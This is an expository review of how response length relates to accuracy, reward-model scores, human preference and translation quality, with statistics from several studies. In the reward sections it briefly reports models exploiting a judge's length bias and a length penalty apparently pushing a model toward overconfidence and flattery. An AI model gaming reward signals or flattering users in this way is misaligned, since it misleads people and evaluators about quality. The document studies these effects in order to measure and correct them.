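Feng and colleagues dropped questions that a model always or never gets right, because these can't show how reasoning length relates to correctness within a question. Dropping them is reasonable for finding the direction of the relation, but it changes the size of the correlation and the population it describes.

Take the within-question correlation over all questions. The uniform ones add nothing to the covariance or to the variation in correctness, but they do add variation in length. If the mixed questions account for a share m of the within-question variance in length, then:

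correlation over all questions = √m × correlation over mixed questions

In Su and colleagues' data, R1-Preview gave both correct and incorrect responses to only 1,424 of the 7,500 MATH questions (19 percent). If length varies equally on all questions, a correlation of −0.3 over these mixed questions becomes −0.13 over the whole set. The −0.3 figure is the relevant one for someone choosing among existing responses, because the choice can't change the result on a question where the responses are all correct or all incorrect. A developer setting one length policy for all questions needs to include those questions too.

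The dropped questions also differ from model to model. R1-Distill had 3,122 mixed questions on the same data, more than twice as many, so the two models' within-question correlations would be based on different sets of questions. Fewer questions are dropped when each is sampled more times. A model with a 95 percent chance of answering a question correctly will get all of 10 samples right about 60 percent of the time, but all of 64 samples right only about 4 percent of the time.

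The questions that a model always gets wrong may be the most serious loss. The model might solve some of them if it could reason for much longer, and data that exclude them can't show that benefit.

### Opposite signs in the same data

No study here establishes that response length and accuracy are related in opposite directions within and across questions when a reasoning model answers each question repeatedly. Both relations are mostly negative. The closest case is R1-Distill on GSM8K, where accuracy rises across the four shortest responses to a question but is lower overall on questions with longer responses.

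The correlations do have opposite signs in people. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles and reasoning models' attempts at the same puzzles. The figures below relate success to the logarithm of the time taken or tokens written.

| | Attempts at the same puzzle | Across puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.24 | −0.54 |
| Reasoning models | −0.23 | −1.21 |

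People's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, yet puzzles that more people solved took less time. These two relations nearly cancel in the pooled data, where successful attempts lasted only about 8 percent longer, so pooling weakens the relation without reversing it. Failed attempts at the same puzzle may be shorter because some people give up early, but the data don't identify participants, so more careful people may instead be both slower and more successful.

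For the models, both figures are negative. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the first figure compares different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model.

Wang's data on a logical reasoning task come closer to a sign reversal. All six models wrote longer traces when they were wrong, but once Wang controlled for the item, successful traces were longer (+0.31). This is too little evidence to establish a reversal, because each model made only five to eight errors and the figure became −0.50 when Wang analyzed people and models together on the items they shared.

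Gjølbye and colleagues found that a related correlation changed sign after they adjusted for length. They tracked a model's internal state as it wrote and calculated how directly the state moved from its starting point to its end point. For reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between a question's difficulty and the directness of the path was −0.73 before the adjustment and +0.41 after it. Longer paths are almost automatically less direct, and harder questions produce longer paths. The result does not directly show whether longer reasoning is more accurate.

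### What a larger token budget does

Even a perfect within-question comparison doesn't show how a higher token limit would affect accuracy. Suppose a model solves a question in 1,000 tokens half the time. Otherwise it tries a second approach, which brings the total to 3,000 tokens and succeeds 40 percent of the time. Length and accuracy are negatively related because the short traces are always right and the long ones are usually wrong. But raising the limit from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens would increase accuracy from 50 to 70 percent, because the second approach sometimes succeeds after the first fails. The long traces are less accurate only because they come from attempts where the first approach failed.

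The developer can still use the negative relation to choose between traces. Sampling two at the higher limit and keeping the shorter one raises accuracy from 70 to 85 percent.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, measured both relations. In one setup, they asked models to use different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let the models decide how much to reason, sampled five responses per question and ranked them by length. Many of their tasks were built to make long reasoning fail, such as simple counting questions surrounded by irrelevant mathematics. The tasks also included Zebra Puzzles, logic puzzles in which clues determine how to fill in a grid.

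| Task and model | As the requested budget grows | Longer responses to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with distractors, Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy falls | Less accurate |
| Counting with distractors, DeepSeek R1 | Little change | Less accurate |
| Zebra Puzzles, Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy rises overall, with a dip | Less accurate |
| Largest Zebra Puzzles, o3 | Accuracy rises | Less accurate |

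The last two rows have opposite signs for the same model and puzzles, much as in the example with two approaches. The responses came from separate runs with different instructions, so this isn't a reversal within one set of data. The first row is evidence that more reasoning can itself reduce accuracy, since Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 as its reasoning grew. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. The budgets were only requests, and Gema and colleagues found just a modest correlation between the amount requested and the amount used.

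Comparisons between models are even less informative about the effect of length. Feng and colleagues plotted each model's average length against its accuracy and found no consistent pattern, which they attribute to differences in style. Some models check their work at length without becoming less accurate.

Wang proposes an experiment that would answer the budget question more directly. Researchers would assign token budgets at random to repeated runs of the same model on the same question, and ask for a final answer in the same way whenever the reasoning ends or the budget runs out. The quantity of interest is

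P(correct | do(budget = b), model, question)

Assigning budgets at random keeps difficulty from influencing them, and asking for an answer at the limit keeps responses from counting as wrong merely because they ran out of budget. Accuracy could then rise with the budget even if the longest traces at every budget were the least accurate.

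## Response length, reward and human preference

The quality of advice or an explanation, unlike the correctness of a mathematical answer, depends largely on what people prefer, and they may prefer long responses for good or bad reasons. A reward model may give long responses high scores because they contain more useful content, because padding itself raises the score, or because responses to prompts that require length also tend to score high. Comparing responses to the same prompt rules out only the last of these causes.

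A better model's total effect on preference can differ from its effect at fixed length. In an invented example, raters prefer the new model's answers to the old model's 73 percent of the time, a total effect of 23 points above an even split. Greater accuracy, which takes no extra space, accounts for 10 of those points, worked examples for 8 and repetition for 5. The effect at fixed length is only 10 points, because equalizing the lengths removes the benefit of the worked examples along with that of the repetition. The 13-point difference between the two effects doesn't show how much of the extra length was useful.

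### How much of the reward gain was length?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a language model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the resulting improvement came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three data sets. WebGPT has questions with human preferences, Stack has technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences.

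| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs where the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Within-prompt correlation, length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, correlated length with reward among the eight, and averaged the correlations over prompts, so differences between prompts can't explain the high correlations. The reward models also relied on length far more than the small imbalance in the training pairs would suggest. They learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer response. However, a reward model trained to prefer harmless responses had a correlation of about −0.3,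 perhaps because a short refusal is often the safest response.

To calculate the last row, they sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. They averaged these differences, weighted by the number of responses in each band, and divided the result by the overall gain. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands.

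The bands hold length fixed but mix responses to different prompts, which can distort the result. Suppose training lengthens the response to prompt A from 100 to 200 tokens and raises its reward from 1 to 2. It also lengthens the response to prompt B from 200 to 300 tokens and raises its reward from 3 to 4. Only the 200-token band has responses from both before and after training. It contains B's old response, with a reward of 3, and A's new one, with a reward of 2. The reward appears to fall by 1 at fixed length, although it rose by 1 for each prompt. Few bands on WebGPT and Stack contained many responses from both before and after training, so Singhal and colleagues also trained models with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. The share on WebGPT was then 15 percent, but the overall gain was only 0.20.

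They also trained models to reach a target length, without a reward model. Language models simulating human raters preferred the resulting responses to the starting model's about as often as they preferred responses from ordinary training (56 against 58 percent on WebGPT, 59 against 58 on Stack and 64 against 63 on RLCD). Training for length must have changed something besides length, because choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48 percent of comparisons on WebGPT and 52 percent on RLCD, even though those responses were longer than the ones from the length-trained models.

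Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often had mixed results. On WebGPT, it removed the positive correlation between length and reward but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70 to 62 percent. But the language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter responses than before training, and the simulated raters preferred its responses to those of the ordinarily trained model 57 percent of the time.

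### The pooled and within-prompt figures for newer reward models

Later work confirms that length still matters but finds much weaker correlations. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested five reward models on 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark described below. The within-prompt correlations between length and reward ranged from −0.06 to +0.17, and the oldest model had the highest. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the correlations for the four newer models were all within 0.03 of zero. Singhal and colleagues used different prompts and different models to write the responses, so better reward models may not explain the whole change.

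In this experiment, the absolute correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval, averaged over the five reward models, was 0.316 when the data were pooled and 0.103 within prompts in the same data. Pooling made the relation look about three times as strong. Because the averages use absolute values, they can't show whether any reward model's pooled and within-prompt correlations have opposite signs.

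A reward model whose scores have a low average correlation with length can still be swayed by length when a good short response competes with a worse long one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect responses written in different styles. The benchmark's top-ranked reward model was right 89 percent of the time when length and formatting favored the correct response, but only 47 percent when they favored the incorrect one.

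### Predicting the win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and also uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The raw win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that this rate is sensitive to length. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its ordinary answers fell from 50 to 22.9 percent, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3 percent.

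Their correction first fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The logistic function comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. The model term represents the model's overall advantage over the baseline, and the instruction term adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. The coefficient φ measures the effect of length, and the tanh function flattens this effect, so an answer four times as long gets little more credit than one three times as long.

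The second step sets the length difference to zero, predicts the probability of winning for every instruction, and averages the predictions. Suppose the model and instruction terms are zero and φ is 0.8. The formula then gives the model a 65 percent chance of winning when its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and 50 percent when the lengths are equal, so the model's whole advantage comes from length.

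| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | 10 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 20 |
| Samba-CoE, best of 16 | 1,578 | 27.0% | 31.5% | 0 |

The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues suggest that these models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. The correction also made it harder to raise the win rate by being verbose. GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate was 41.9 percent with concise answers and 51.6 percent with detailed ones. The concise answers may still score lower because they left out useful content or because the correction was incomplete.

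Correcting the win rate for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.07). Because Arena ratings also reflect people's preference for longer responses, the closer agreement suggests that the judge had favored length more than people do, but not that the corrected win rate measures quality independently of length.

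The correction has a weakness related to pooling. Comparing two answers to the same instruction cancels any prompt offset, but each instruction has only one pair, so the regression has to estimate φ by comparing instructions where the model wrote relatively long answers with instructions where it wrote relatively short ones. If a model writes more when it knows more, φ will include some of the benefit of knowledge. Dubois and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this by truncating a model's bad answers, so that the regression attributes the losses to their shortness. To prevent this, they added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor performance to the model first.

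### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena applies a similar correction to human votes, which its developers call style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it in August 2024. Style control adds four features to the regression behind the leaderboard's Bradley–Terry scores: the differences between the two responses in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The length feature is

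(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The length feature is 0.02 when comparing a response of 520 tokens with one of 500, but 0.33 when comparing 40 tokens with 20, because 20 extra tokens are more noticeable in a short response. All models share the same style coefficients, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate φ for each model. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

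With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Non-collapsibility, described earlier, may explain part of the change in scores.

Li and colleagues call length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator. "Mediator" is the better description when comparing models, because the model affects how long the response is, and the Arena picks the model before the response is written. The raw score therefore estimates the total effect, which is how often people prefer a model's responses as written. Someone choosing a chatbot to please its users may want this measure.

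The adjusted score is meant to estimate the part of the effect that doesn't pass through length, but content affects both length and preference. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation. The regression may attribute some of the explanation's value to its length and so underrate models that explain their answers well. Li and colleagues planned randomized trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

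Leaderboards have since extended the method. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to the Arena's controls, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Researchers still report length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, often beside the raw ones. Reporting both is useful because a model that improves on only one has probably changed the length of its responses.

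### Rewriting a response at another length

A more direct way to study length is to change it while keeping the content fixed. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each response at about the length of the other, by adding or removing filler and repetition. A separate classifier checked that the meaning stayed the same. They also wrote versions of similar length with different content, for example with details removed.

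They then scored the original pairs and the rewritten ones with a reward model. They counted a pair as biased by length if more than half of its rewrites reversed the model's preference, which happened for 47 percent of pairs. The figure doesn't apply to preference data in general, because they had selected pairs where the longer response won. A reward model may also react to clumsy rewriting, not just length. Rewrites that changed neither length nor meaning could test for this.

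For the biased pairs, Kim and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer the originally rejected response to the shortened version of the winner. The new labels come from the original reward model rather than from people, so the method assumes that this model judges content correctly once the lengths match.

The result was tested on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 25 to 49 percent. A coin flip would score 50 percent, and a reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100, so the rise shows that the preference for longer responses weakened, but not that the model judged content better. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, accuracy was about 50 percent before and after.

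The language models trained on these rewards provide better evidence. Kim and colleagues compared them with Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Reward used in training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| Same model, retrained on rewritten pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The raw win rate rose even though the responses were about half as long. A judge's bias toward length can't explain that increase, so the retrained reward probably improved their content.

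### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, used a causal graph that also covers features nobody has thought to measure. In their graph, a preference between two responses can have two causes: how well each response meets the prompt's needs, and artifacts, which are features of the responses unrelated to the prompt, such as padding, bold text or a stock opening phrase. A good reward model should respond only to the first cause.

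Ordinary preference data can't always separate the effect of a response's length from the effect of how well it fits the prompt. Suppose the response that fits better is always longer, by an amount exactly proportional to its advantage in fit. Then a reward model that uses only fit and one that uses only length make identical predictions.

Liu and colleagues weakened this link by adding responses written for other prompts. A response written for the prompt beats one that wasn't, and two responses written for other prompts tie. A long, well-formatted response to another prompt therefore loses or ties, so length and formatting predict the winner less well. Singhal and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this idea in 2023. It reduced the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35 and slightly raised the reward model's accuracy.

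The full method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 percent, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6. When Liu and colleagues trained a language model on the new reward, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which a regression estimates for responses of equal length, was 52.5 percent, compared with 33.5 for the ordinary reward. The raw win rate, which is based on the judge's choices between responses as written, rose only from 41.1 to 43.3 percent, while the average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters.

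The method doesn't treat all length as an artifact. If a prompt calls for a detailed answer, the extra detail helps the response satisfy the prompt, so the added length belongs to the first cause. But borrowed responses are usually off topic and easy to reject, so a reward model can't learn from them whether the third paragraph of an on-topic response is useful or padding.

### A correction fitted to pooled data

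Another approach is to correct the scores for length without changing the reward model. Huang and colleagues fit a smooth curve of reward against length over responses to many prompts, then subtract the curve's value from each score. When *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this on AlpacaEval, the average absolute pooled correlation with length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

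The covariance formula explains how this can happen. If the curve is a straight line and s is the share of the variance in length that lies between prompts, then:

pooled slope = s · between-prompt slope + (1 − s) · within-prompt slope

Subtracting the pooled slope leaves a within-prompt slope of

s · (within-prompt slope − between-prompt slope)

For example, suppose reward rises by 1 point per 100 words within prompts and by 3 points between them, and s is one half. The pooled slope is 2, and the correction leaves a slope of −1 within prompts. The pooled correlation is now zero, but the reward model gives a higher score to the shorter of two responses to the same prompt.

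*Reward Bias Substitution* compared this method with one by Fein and colleagues, which removes a direction in the reward model's activations that separates long from short responses to the same prompt. The win rates below are length-controlled and compare the response with the highest corrected reward out of 64 against the one with the highest original reward.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After pooled correction | After same-prompt correction | Win rate, pooled correction | Win rate, same-prompt correction |
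|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The pooled correction reversed the sign of the within-prompt correlation for all three Skywork models. The same-prompt correction brought all five correlations closer to zero and led to better choices with four of the reward models, although most gains were small. The two corrections also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that fitting within prompts caused the better results.

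For the Allen Institute model, length and reward may be positively correlated in the pooled data but negatively correlated within prompts. The within-prompt correlation was −0.061 before the correction, which is unlikely to be due to chance with 64 responses to each of 512 prompts. The correction made it more negative, which suggests that the pooled curve sloped upward. This is only indirect evidence of a sign reversal, because the slope is inferred from the correction's effect and the curve may rise over some lengths and fall over others.

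On the mathematics problems, the pooled correction raised the within-prompt correlations of all four newer models to between +0.07 and +0.15. This is probably because harder problems get longer answers with lower rewards, so the pooled curve slopes downward and subtracting it favors longer answers. With the Allen Institute model, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

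### When training turns to other features

A correction that works on existing responses can still have side effects once a language model trains on the corrected reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how removing one bias can lead the model to exploit another. Its main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward with a penalty for each token. Each row below averages four training runs.

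| Length penalty | Average tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Trivia accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 per 100 tokens | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 per 100 tokens | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also became more confident and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well (AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. One possible explanation is that reward models tend to favor confident wording, and cutting words such as "probably" makes a response both shorter and more confident. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. It also used only one reward model and one language model, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the lowest trivia score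 runs from 29 to 52 percent.

The accompanying proof shows why scores on a fixed set of responses can't predict such side effects. It treats length, a second surface feature and true quality as three normally distributed features of a response, and the reward is their sum. Training has a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. Removing length from the reward then changes the average of each feature after training by

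−(covariance of the feature with length) / β

The covariance is calculated over the starting model's own responses. Removing length from the reward lowers quality if that model's longer responses tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. The covariances in a fixed test set may be quite different, so the same correction can help one language model and harm another even when its test scores are identical. A developer therefore has to generate responses using the corrected reward and measure their quality, along with features such as confidence and agreement with the user.

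*Reward Bias Substitution* also found a link between length and flattery in 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were 73 characters shorter on average when the analysis ignored which post each response answered, and 125 characters shorter when it gave each post its own baseline and adjusted more fully for differences between models. Ignoring the posts thus seems to have weakened the relation without changing its sign. A penalty on length could therefore encourage flattery too, although in the training experiment the model did not give way significantly more often when a user challenged its answer.

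The paper surveys 30 published methods for reducing reward bias. Five lowered true quality in at least one test, and none came with enough measurements of other features to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

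## Accuracy and fluency among translations of one sentence

Lim and colleagues found that accuracy tends to fall as fluency rises among translations of the same sentence, but that the two rise together when translations of many sentences are pooled. This reconciles two views of translation. Translators have long treated accuracy and fluency as competing goals, because a translation that captures every detail of the source can read awkwardly. Researchers who evaluate translations have often found that accurate translations tend to be fluent too, and that human raters struggle to separate the two qualities. The sign reversal is real, although sentence length probably contributes to the correlations at both levels.

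### Accuracy and fluency as probabilities

Let x be a source sentence and y a translation of it. Lim and colleagues measure accuracy by how probable the source is given the translation, log p(x|y), and fluency by how probable the translation is on its own, log p(y). They estimated both with NLLB-200, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters. Two of their three collections also had human ratings of accuracy and fluency, with a maximum of 25. The table shows three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book."

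| Translation | Rated accuracy | log p(x\|y) | Rated fluency | log p(y) | log p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | −10.81 | 25.0 | −56.0 | −10.31 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | −6.13 | 24.7 | −64.0 | −12.13 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | −6.44 | 23.0 | −70.0 | −14.75 |

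In the human ratings, every gain in accuracy comes with a loss of fluency. "Gab" means "gave", which is less precise than "issued", while people typically use "stellte ... aus" only in formal writing. The probabilities show the same trade-off between the first two translations, but the second scores higher than the third on both measures.

Bayes' rule explains why a trade-off should arise:

log p(x|y) + log p(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

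The last term is the same for every translation of one source. A translator who considers only the most probable translations therefore keeps the sum of accuracy and fluency nearly constant, so a gain in accuracy must come with a roughly equal loss of fluency. Accuracy and fluency are negatively correlated whenever their sum varies less than it would if they were uncorrelated, even if the sum is not strictly constant. Lim and colleagues list eight translations of the refund sentence, and although the most probable is about 1,750 times as probable as the least, the correlation between log p(x|y) and log p(y) across the eight is −0.92.

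A developer who chooses the translation with the highest sum of accuracy and fluency in the table would pick the first. Halving the weight on fluency would change the choice to the second. Lim and colleagues suggest adjusting these weights to the kind of text, since accuracy matters more in a legal document and fluency may matter more in informal conversation.

### A simulation with numbers in place of sentences

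To test the argument, Lim and colleagues replaced sentences with lists of numbers drawn from a joint normal distribution, which let them calculate every probability exactly. They generated 10,000 candidate translations for each source and kept the 10% with the highest p(y|x).

In the simplest case, each sentence is a single number. Suppose sources and translations both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, and the source is 1.8. Fluency is highest at y = 0, the most common value. Accuracy is highest at y = 1.8/0.9 = 2, and p(y|x) is highest at y = 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. Good candidates therefore lie around 1.62, where moving towards 2 raises accuracy and lowers fluency. If the source is 0, all three peaks are at 0 and there is no trade-off. The simulation also showed no trade-off for the most typical source, and a stronger trade-off for more unusual sources.

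Lim and colleagues then simulated 100 sources at a time, with one, two, four or eight numbers per sentence. Most sources showed a trade-off between accuracy and fluency, but the pooled correlations were positive, at 0.399, 0.159, 0.113 and 0.109 respectively. All the sentences in a run had the same length, so the reversal can arise without differences in length. But these pooled correlations are much weaker than those in real translations.

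### Three collections of real translations

| Collection | Source segments | Translations per segment | Pooled correlation, probabilities | Pooled correlation, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRITT, translation studies in 13 language pairs | 399 | 10.9 | 0.625 | No ratings |
| RLTC, translations by learners | 1,079 | 10.5 | 0.685 | −0.085 |
| MTMQM, machine translations from WMT | 11,219 | 9.9 | 0.675 | 0.392 |

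Lim and colleagues also calculated a separate correlation for each source segment. In every collection, most were negative for both the probabilities and the ratings. Some were positive, so the reversal isn't strictly Simpson's paradox. With a second translation model, the pooled correlations were between 0.689 and 0.801.

When errors are rare, most correlations can be negative even if accuracy and fluency are unrelated. Suppose one of ten translations has an accuracy error and, independently, one has a fluency error. Nine times in ten, the errors fall in different translations and the correlation is −0.11. Otherwise, they fall in the same translation and the correlation is +1, so the average is zero. Lim and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling the scores among the translations of each source sentence and comparing the resulting correlations with the real ones. The difference was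 significant in every collection.

### How much of this is length?

Total log-probabilities fall as texts get longer, and this alone can produce a positive pooled correlation. Lim and colleagues list twelve translations of a 48-word passage about a charity in Ghana. The log p(y) of these translations lies between −848 and −498, compared with −70 to −43 for translations of the eight-word refund sentence. Every translation of the refund sentence scores higher on both fluency and accuracy than every translation of the charity passage, regardless of translation quality.

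Differences in length can also strengthen the negative correlation among translations of one source. Three of the twelve translations of the charity passage leave out its second sentence. They have the highest log p(y), because they are shorter, and the lowest log p(x|y), because the model can't recover the missing sentence. The correlation between the two measures is −0.93 across all twelve translations but −0.35 across the nine that include both sentences. Omitting a sentence does reduce accuracy, but the apparent gain in fluency comes mostly from having fewer words.

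The near-constant product can't fully explain the measured trade-off either, because the estimated probabilities don't satisfy Bayes' rule. Subtracting log p(y|x) from the sum of accuracy and fluency should give log p(x), which is the same for all translations of one source. But the result ranges from −855 to −578 across translations of the charity passage. It probably varies because NLLB-200 was trained to translate and estimates a text's probability poorly without a source.

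Later work has used measures that are less directly tied to length. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, studied 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels. They measured fluency by how closely a paragraph's grammar resembled that of novels originally written in English, and accuracy with CometKiwi, an automatic metric that compares a translation with its source. Longer paragraphs scored lower on both, which raised the pooled correlation. It was −0.037 before they controlled for length and −0.083 afterwards. With the same control, the correlation was −0.078 for human translations but +0.013 for those by TranslateGemma, a recent language model. These results confirm that length can hide a negative relation, but they don't measure the trade-off within a source because they pool different source paragraphs.

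*EPIC-EuroParl-UdS* (Kunilovskaya and Pollkläsener, 2026) uses English and German speeches from the European Parliament to compare each translation's average log-probability per word on its own with its average given the source. The two were negatively related only in simpler segments. In harder segments they were positively related, so translations that departed further from the source were also less fluent. This comparison also includes translations of different sources, so difficulty could produce the positive relation, much as it does for answers to easy and hard questions.

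### Human ratings support only one reversal

Each rating starts at 25 and loses 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error. Among the machine translations, most of the correlations within sources are negative, but the pooled correlation is 0.392. Among the learners' translations, the pooled correlation is −0.085, so pooling weakened the negative relation without reversing it. Lim and colleagues count both cases as Simpson's paradox because their definition includes relations that disappear when the data are pooled.

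They suggest that a ceiling may have hidden a positive pooled correlation among the learners' translations, where 70.6 percent of accuracy ratings and 63.5 percent of fluency ratings were the maximum. For the machine translations, the figures were 58.4 and 55.6 percent. A ceiling hides differences among good translations, but its presence doesn't show what the correlation would otherwise have been.

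Length may affect the human ratings too, because a longer passage has more room for both accuracy and fluency errors, which would raise the pooled correlation. The rating method may also exaggerate the trade-off among translations of the same source. Annotators assign each error to one category, so if they call an awkward phrase a mistranslation in one version and a style error in another, the same flaw lowers accuracy in the first and fluency in the second.

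The ratings also give little support to the explanation based on probabilities. Sources with a strong trade-off in the probabilities didn't tend to have a strong one in the ratings (the correlations were 0.003 and 0.022). The simulation predicted stronger trade-offs for improbable sources, a tendency that was weak in the probabilities and weakly reversed in the ratings. Accuracy and fluency do seem to trade off within sources on both measures, but perhaps for different reasons.

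### The same trade-off between translation systems

*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examines the question for whole systems instead of single translations. The paper calls a system natural if its output, taken as a whole, is hard to distinguish from text originally written in the target language. The most accurate system possible produces a particular range of texts, which would match natural writing only by coincidence, so a system almost always has to give up some accuracy to be perfectly natural. For example, the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" shows that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural but loses this information, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

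To estimate the trade-off, the paper used Gemini 1.5 Flash to generate 1,024 German translations of each test sentence, then selected the best one under many weightings of accuracy and fluency. Average accuracy fell as average fluency rose. This is weak evidence for the theory, because it would happen with almost any set of candidates. Putting more weight on fluency can't make the selected translations less fluent or more accurate on average.

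The human ratings of real systems are more informative. In the 2024 WMT competition, accuracy and fluency rose together among weaker systems but tended to move in opposite directions among the best ones, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. Developers can therefore expect gains in both when improving a poor system, but improving a leading system may mean trading one for the other. Part of the negative relation among the best systems may, however, come from looking only at those systems, which is selection on a collider.

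### Which metric wins depends on the systems

The trade-off also affects the evaluation of automatic metrics. WMT organizers rank translation systems by the total penalty for human-marked errors, then check how well each metric reproduces this ranking. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) examined five such data sets from 2023 and 2024. In 26 to 33 percent of system pairs, one system was more accurate and the other more fluent. A metric that gives one overall score can't match both the accuracy ranking and the fluency ranking of these pairs.

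The systems differed more in accuracy than in fluency, with an average variance between systems of 0.36 for accuracy penalties and 0.12 for fluency penalties. As a result, the total penalty ordered 96 percent of system pairs the same way as accuracy and 76 percent the same way as fluency. A metric that is sensitive to accuracy therefore has an advantage, partly because of which systems entered the competition.

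Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems to test this. For every segment, the first system received the most accurate available translation, the second the next most accurate, and so on. They built another set the same way, but ranked the translations by fluency. Combining the two sets gave accuracy and fluency a more equal influence and changed the order of the 13 metrics.

| Metric | System pairs ordered correctly, original systems (rank) | System pairs ordered correctly, balanced systems (rank) |
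|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 88.9% (1) | 80.5% (7) |
| MetricX, retrained by Shayegh and colleagues | 86.2% (7) | 83.3% (3) |

This is scorer reordering. Both metrics still agree with human raters on most pairs, but the better choice depends on the systems under comparison.

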